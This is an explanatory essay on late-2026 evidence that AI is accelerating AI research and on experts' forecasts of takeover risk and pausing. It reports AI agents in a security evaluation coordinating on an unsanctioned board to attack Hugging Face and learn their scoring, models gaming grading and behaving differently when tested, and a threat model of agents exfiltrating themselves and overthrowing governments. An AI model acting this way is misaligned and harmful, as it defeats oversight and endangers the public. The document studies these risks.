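The project also checked its scenario against actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the scenario, takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends at 33 months. At 65% of the pace, it would start at 32 months and end at 51, which means it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

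But the average included things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The amount AI was speeding up research, the measure closest to an intelligence explosion, had reached only about 17% of what the scenario predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that this measure was now five months ahead of the scenario.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

They based that conclusion on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave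 it free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

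The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR offered two possible reasons for this lower figure. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

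METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). However, much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but not METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the change.

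METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Some people close to the subject had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose models of AI progress others in this debate use, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's own simulation gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

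### Why 1.7 times is a lot

The project estimates that Anthropic is progressing 1.7 times as fast because of AI. METR's numbers give roughly the same figure. If the pace of progress doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74.

This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

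AI progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers develop, and from more training compute, which METR found had not grown unusually fast. If each normally contributes half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress while training compute contributes the same as before. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

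Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the pace of improvement in algorithms is proportional to:

(labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contribute half of normal progress, AI would have to make researchers almost six times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold.

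Even that may be too low, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic has been progressing quickly for months, so its researchers now need more help to keep up the same pace. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up, which she compares to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because people in large groups get in each other's way.

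Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up, surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

### What each method predicts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this evidence into a date for SAR:

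| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
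| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI will not speed up research any more than it does today. Even so, the recent pace would be enough to reach SAR by the end of 2027. The extrapolation of staff reports gives the latest date. The AI Futures Project thinks its assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious, but also that the reports may be too optimistic.

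Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, and humans supervised the work. This increase is very fast, but there are only a few months of data, and the last tasks to automate could be much harder than the first.

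To get the February date, the project ran the model with many different settings and discarded most of the runs, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, AI's research taste had usually reached that of a typical human researcher by September 2026, so little further progress was needed to reach SAR. When the project also required AI's effect in May to have been only 1.2 times, the predicted date was later.

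This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but a few months earlier the model had assigned the matching runs a very low probability. The match could mean that their unusual settings are right, or that the model is missing something. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no strong conclusions.

The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's information about itself, so one mistake could affect several dates. If Anthropic's recent progress had a different cause, the straight-line method and the filtered simulation would both lose most of their support.

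### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) adds evidence from a different company. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

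AI agents have improved rapidly by these measures, but they still have a long way to go. A system that fails at more than half of the half-day tasks people give it cannot replace a research team. Researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably kept some work for themselves because they expected AI to do it badly. If so, the success rate across all research would be lower.

OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a company trains a language model to predict text, before teaching it to solve problems or follow instructions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code.

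For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

Loss is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it leaves out a large part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for good answers. So between 2022 and 2025 the models improved much faster than their loss, and a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not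 mean AI is improving seven times as fast.

The capabilities indices do not show the same sharp break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. A model could then improve greatly at predicting text without improving as much at using extra thinking time.

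The sudden fall in loss could also have an ordinary explanation. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and used computing power it already had, loss would fall quickly for a while without much help from AI. On this account, the fall should slow once the company has caught up, so the next few models will be a fairly good test.

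### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

A similar explanation may apply to Anthropic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress at the frontier also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. OpenAI had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it accelerated by about the same amount.

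So each company has doubled its pace only once. Nostalgebraist asks why the later change should have a different cause from the earlier one, since Anthropic might have adopted the same kind of training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It examined four measures of ability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models as the main cause.

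METR's position is compatible with some of this. It accepted that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Better training methods could have started the faster pace, and help from AI could now be sustaining it. But METR's reasons for its view are redacted, and the public benchmark data cannot settle the question.

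The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He suggested that the cause could be experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR had ruled out training compute but not experimental compute. Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend.

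Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips to test those ideas. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

He worked this out further in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to:

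(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' labour and the company increases research compute by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and the extra compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and taking 55% of that reduces AI's share to about 44%.

The calculation assumes that extra compute does not become more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it. That is probably false, because chips are scarce and Anthropic would have to take some from training or from customers. If extra compute does become more expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI's share of the acceleration would be larger. But according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about two and a half times with each doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

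Anthropic would have moved the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, so in one sense AI would still be the cause. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because a company can move chips from other uses only until experiments have all of them. After that, experimental compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply, and progress may slow somewhat.

### How much faster are the researchers?

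Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers by anything like seven to twelve times. The figure of twelve came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where employees answered with emoji. He suspects people are thinking of their best experiences. With AI, he wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, but AI does not make all his work five times faster.

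He tests the idea by asking what a company would give up to keep such a tool. If its best AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them to losing the AI. This assumes that one person working seven times as fast is worth 49 people, so a company with the AI could keep one researcher in 49 and do as well as it would with its full staff and no AI. By a similar calculation, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing the AI.

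OpenAI had asked its staff nearly the same question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

The 1.3 figure is probably too low for Anthropic, because it comes from another company and compares the newest AI with an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, 1.3 is far below 12, and the lower figure comes from a question that makes people think about what they would lose.

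Google DeepMind's recent success gives him another reason for doubt. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it among the leading developers, partly because they assumed OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. DeepMind's Gemini 4 then largely caught up with its rivals' public models, although DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help were already the main factor in who leads, DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up.

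### From AI research to everything else

Even if Anthropic's acceleration is real and AI caused it, it is only evidence about AI research. In the AI Futures Model, getting from SAR to TED-AI takes more of the same kind of research, done faster. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They think AI will need data and experience from fields where progress is slow, so a company could have superhuman AI researchers for years without having AI that beats experts at law, management or biology. METR's report contains no evidence against this view.

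*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI on 17 November 2026, suggests that this gap currently exists. Epoch AI gave six recent models open-ended tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

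The models' mistakes are relevant to SAR as well as TED-AI. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These are largely failures of research taste, the skill that the project expects AI to develop next. But preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. AI may therefore have good research taste only where it can measure success.

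The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research mostly has measurable results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees with sceptics that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, but argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results a computer can check. These include pretraining loss, how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how quickly an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

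One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing a good measure. An AI trained on a bad measure will learn to score well without becoming more capable, and people have to create the data and training tasks that prevent this. Patel answered that machine-learning researchers already do much of this work without being experts in other fields. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text.

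Patel also thinks that narrow research produces general benefits. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. GPT-6 still cannot edit his videos, but it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If AI researchers fit that much progress into one year, he expects the resulting AI to be on its way to surpassing humans at everything. He expects superintelligence by 2030, later than the AI Futures Project does.

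His examples are good evidence that better learning methods spread to new tasks, but weaker evidence about how quickly this happens in fields without clear right answers, where reinforcement learning has less to reward. His study of data covered pretraining, so it does not show that AI could create good training tasks for management or original research without help from people who do those jobs. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about much the same point in their debate that month.

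### The record of past forecasts

People have more often underestimated recent AI progress than overestimated it. This weakens the most obvious reason to discount a forecast like this one, which is that people have often expected too much from new technology. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

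Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score was already 94% in September.

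This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it doesn't show that the AI Futures Project is right. Revenue and mathematics scores are easy to measure, while the disagreement is mostly about work that is hard to measure. The project has also erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in its first year, and the project's December 2025 forecasts now look too slow. The latest revision was the largest yet and came five days after the METR report that prompted it.

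Mowshowitz also expects AI to advance far more rapidly in 2027 than in previous years, but he thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though without a deliberate slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given point. In the uplift calculation, for example, shortening Kokotajlo's doubling time by six weeks brings the Automated Coder forward by six months.

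## What Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil said in November 2026

In the three weeks after METR published its report on Anthropic, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each said publicly what they now expected. Christiano wanted AI companies to stop one kind of research immediately. Kokotajlo wanted them to slow down substantially, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

### Christiano's warning

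Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and previously led alignment research at OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, though he gave his November forecasts as a private citizen. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years. He already saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

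Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if developers don't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. In the first of three lectures in Toronto, he called a takeover within three years at full speed "something like a coin flip", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

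These figures also roughly indicate how he expects a superintelligence to behave. If only a superintelligence could take over within the year, a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that a superintelligence, if built, would take over within months of its creation more than 30% of the time.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die.

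*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how he thinks this could happen. A swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

Häggström compares this to a far worse version of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked. So AI agents have already worked together against their developer's wishes, though for a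 much smaller goal than taking over a country.

A government might find it hard to respond even if it noticed in time. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said AI systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether a government or technology company was abusing it.

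Christiano says AI might do this partly because developers train models by rewarding them for high scores instead of for actually helping people. Models are learning to game the grading, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. They can also detect when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, so good test results may not show how they will act later.

He thinks that better grading will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The main hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to trust a solution from systems they did not yet know how to control.

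He expects all this soon because AI is taking over AI research. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his view because of METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The mathematical results are weaker evidence about research taste because a computer can check them.

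### Why he wants a pause now

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In Toronto he described the pause more broadly as not training "bigger, smarter models", but he did not suggest giving up AI.

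His reason is that companies may later need to slow down and find that they can't. A company that has automated its research might find its AI systems beginning to behave dangerously. It could stop, but China might already have stolen the weights or the methods and could carry on alone. The US government would then have to choose between continuing work it considered unsafe and letting China get ahead. Christiano called this one of the most likely routes to "an extremely bad situation".

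Theft does not seem difficult at the moment. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They had reached internal Slack messages or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing the problem would take months, possibly six to twelve.

On his own forecast, a year of security work may be too long, because it would take up the whole period in which he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. If algorithms kept improving during that year, the companies might produce their most important secrets before the security work was finished.

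Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, which is a very demanding condition. He also described competition as a race to the bottom, in which each developer thinks someone else will go ahead if it doesn't. A pause by those two companies would leave out Google DeepMind, whose public models have largely caught up with theirs.

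### How much of his gradualism remains

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016. Christiano said he was generally very happy with many of his past predictions.

He still expects AI to speed up AI research in a feedback loop. This loop was already part of his case for a slow takeoff, and his 2021 numbers were consistent with it being quick.

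His view has changed most clearly on how soon the danger could come. He told Patel that what had been a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become "a pretty severe risk" over the next six to twelve months.

He also seems to expect less warning. In 2018 he argued that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. In Toronto he described a scenario much closer to the view he had argued against, in which AI goes from relatively moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months.

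His one-in-three scenario would almost certainly be a fast takeoff by his own four-year test. If superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output begins its first one-year doubling twelve months later, output would have to double between November 2024 and November 2028 for the takeoff to count as slow. If it grew by 3% a year over the first two years, it would have to grow by about 37% a year over the next two, and world output has never grown at anything like that rate.

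This does not mean he has abandoned his earlier view. He had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, and he now gives a two-thirds probability to superintelligence taking longer than a year. But he is less willing to rely on the benefits of a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff helps only if people notice the warning signs and can act on them, and he now thinks risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for either.

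### Kokotajlo and Erdil on whether software is enough

When Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together on his podcast in late November, they agreed more than he had expected. Kokotajlo thought there was more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20%.

Erdil said that he differed from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believed in a "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion that needs hardly any more chips or real-world data, because better AI uses the same chips more efficiently. In Patel's recording, Erdil describes a version that produces ten years of progress in about six months.

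Whether that is possible depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose making the software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling in efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, they will need 1.5 times as long.

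| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 23 months |
| 3 times | 4 years | 57 years |

AI does all the research in both cases, but only one leads to an explosion. Real progress would not follow such simple rules, and companies would add chips over 57 years. But two people who agree that AI is close to automating AI research can still disagree completely about what happens next.

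Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident that the feedback loop would continue through many rounds of improvement, and he gave it a 10–20% chance of doing so over the next three years. If the loop stops early, further progress has to wait for more chips and data, which fits his median of 2040 for full automation.

Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Current AI needs far more data than people do to learn something new, but he thought limits like this would "melt away relatively quickly" once research sped up.

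METR's report supports Kokotajlo most on the first part of this argument, because full automation is easier to believe in if AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But one doubling in the pace of progress is little evidence of whether the loop can continue for ten more rounds, which is what Erdil doubts most.

Another possibility that came up in the conversation was that misalignment could slow the loop down. If AI systems doing research game their grading, a company cannot rely on their results and has to check more of the work itself. This would lower the chance of an explosion, unless the systems cheated only in ways that people didn't notice.

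### How would more powerful AI treat people?

Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he does not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but thinks misaligned AI will probably be in charge by then unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil was more hopeful.

They disagreed about how AI systems would treat people once the systems far outnumbered and outthought them. The answer depends largely on how relevant it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Patel asked whether superintelligence would be more like our descendants or more like invaders. Both eventually take over, but children usually care about their parents and share many of their values, while invaders may have no interest in the people already there.

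The good behaviour of current AI is real evidence about how later AI will behave. Developers have trained models to be helpful, and models like these may help to train the next generation. But current systems still depend on people, who can retrain them or switch them off. These systems may behave well because they care about people, or because good behaviour earns high scores. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour now, but very different behaviour from AI that no longer needs human approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information about scoring, which fits the second explanation better.

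### Is it too early to pause?

Erdil thought it was too early to pause. The episode's subtitle is a line from the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause is useful only if people use the time. If governments and the public don't yet see why it is necessary, they may waste it, or lose patience and end it before AI becomes truly dangerous.

This is a better argument against a general pause than against Christiano's. His pause would give companies a definite task, securing their own computers, which they could do before the public understands superintelligence. Waiting would also be harmful if he is right about security, because nobody can take back algorithms that a rival has already copied. But a pause would still need political support if some companies refused to join.

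Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge. They said that on either forecast, society needs to take seriously how much the world might change and to have a plan that makes sense.

They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Christiano's worry about theft is compatible with this, because companies can secure their computers without being hostile to anyone, and a country with less chance of stealing a decisive lead might accept a treaty more easily. But politicians who defend a pause mainly as a way to beat China could make such a treaty harder to reach.

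### Putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan start instead by asking how AI's abilities turn into effects on the world. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

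Medicine is one of their examples. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues want people to work on this obstacle rather than conclude that progress in medicine must be slow. For instance, people could study whether computer simulations could replace some trials and how regulators might need to change.

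Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI companies and some of their strongest critics for assuming that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. That assumption leads the critics to focus on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

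Their priority is resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A resilient hospital or power grid would keep working when someone attacked it with AI, and recover quickly if it failed. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend entirely on aligning each model or keeping models away from people who would misuse them.

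They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think that most tests of it use tasks that are too easy to check. In their own first tests, they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, that would be good evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast, and it would come from open-ended research, where the evidence is now weakest.

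Their argument about slow adoption has a serious gap, because slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not stop the AI systems in Christiano's scenario. Regulators can delay a drug because its maker needs their permission to sell it, but these systems act without permission and take over computers that people have already connected to the internet.

Resilience would help more, because better-secured computers on the internet would slow the spread of the copies, and officials who had prepared for an emergency would be harder to confuse. Christiano's demand for better security at AI companies is also a form of resilience, though he wants it mainly so that those companies can slow down.

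### Probability or behaviour?

| | Christiano | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How soon could AI far surpass people?** | One-in-three chance within a year without a slowdown | Over 50% before 2029 | About 20% before 2029 | Capabilities improve quickly; self-improvement remains to be tested |
| **Would people keep control?** | Doubtful with current methods | Probably not without a substantial slowdown | More hopeful | Alignment is only one of many defences |
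| **Should developers slow down now?** | Yes, until security improves | Yes, substantially | Too early to pause | Slowing can buy time, but is not the main answer |
| **What is urgent?** | Securing weights and research secrets | Slowing the AI companies | A realistic plan and better relations with China | Resilience and institutional reform |

A simple calculation can show how much the difference in probability matters. The chance of an AI takeover after an intelligence explosion is:

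(chance of an explosion) × (chance of a takeover if there is one)

Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 55%, Erdil puts it at 20%, and both think an explosion would lead to a takeover half the time. The risk of a takeover would then be 27.5% for Kokotajlo and 10% for Erdil. Even a 10% chance of losing control of the future within about two years is an emergency, so Erdil's lower probability doesn't by itself explain why he thinks it is too early to pause.

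Beliefs about how AI will behave can make a much larger difference. If Kokotajlo kept his 55% chance of an explosion but put the chance of it leading to a takeover at only 2%, the risk would fall from 27.5% to 1.1%. He might still worry about war or about who would control the AI, but he would have far less reason to slow its development. These takeover chances are only illustrative, but they suggest that the disagreement about behaviour explains more of the difference in policy.

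Probability matters more for *when* to act. If Erdil's 20% is spread evenly over the period before 2029, about 10% falls in the next year, less than a third of Christiano's figure for superintelligence in that time. Someone with Erdil's forecast can more reasonably wait for better evidence or wider public support, but they would still have to believe that a pause will be possible later, which Christiano doubts.

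Neither difference explains the position of Kapoor and colleagues very well. They disagree with Christiano and Kokotajlo mostly about how much power AI would gain from being highly capable. If institutions and physical limits can restrain even extremely capable AI, strengthening those institutions makes sense whenever the intelligence explosion happens.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives a reason not to wait for these disagreements to end. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of imminent superintelligence, but thinks that their best arguments are about its speed and scale, and that none is decisive. The sceptics must therefore accept that their opponents may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in decisions that affect everyone.

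People can agree on some policies without settling the argument first. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-authors supported independent audits, more openness from AI developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also wanted to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored, the process that Christiano and Kokotajlo fear most.

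## Two ways to slow takeoff: building AI early, or holding back later

People who want a slow takeoff disagree about how to get one. Some think developers should build powerful AI early, while few companies can do it and chips are too scarce for it to improve very quickly. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than developers could. OpenAI argued for an early start in 2023, but by July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking about the need for pacing.

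### OpenAI's argument for starting early

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that building AI early would make a slow takeoff more likely, because it would leave less compute overhang and make coordination easier. It did not argue that having less time is good in itself. If AI arrived late and takeoff were still slow, people would have just as much warning and more years to prepare.

Compute overhang is existing hardware that a new method could use at once. Suppose someone discovers how to run an AI scientist on ten chips. A company with a thousand chips could run a hundred AI scientists that day, and one with ten million could run a million. If the discovery comes late, after chips have piled up, research could speed up enormously overnight. If it comes early, the number of AI scientists can grow only as fast as companies can get more chips.

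Coordination looked easier in 2023 because only a handful of companies led the field. All of them were Western, and most accepted that AI could be very dangerous. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese and some less cautious.

The argument also requires time during takeoff to be more valuable than time before it. That is plausible, because researchers could use each model to help align the next, and governments usually regulate technology after seeing what it does. Suppose hurrying brings human-level AI two years earlier but lengthens takeoff by six months. Hurrying is then worthwhile if each extra month of takeoff is worth more than four months of earlier preparation.

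However, while a company can make AI arrive sooner by working faster, the length of takeoff also depends on its competitors and on how the technology works, so the company might give up the two years without gaining the six months.

### Does hurrying leave less room for a jump?

If human-level AI is built very early, there may be little idle hardware for it to use, but its developer could still buy much more. If the first such AI cost $100 million to train, the developer could probably raise a hundred times as much within a year or two. If it cost $1 trillion, a hundred times as much would be most of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff could therefore be slower if AI came later, because developers would already have used up the easy ways to expand.

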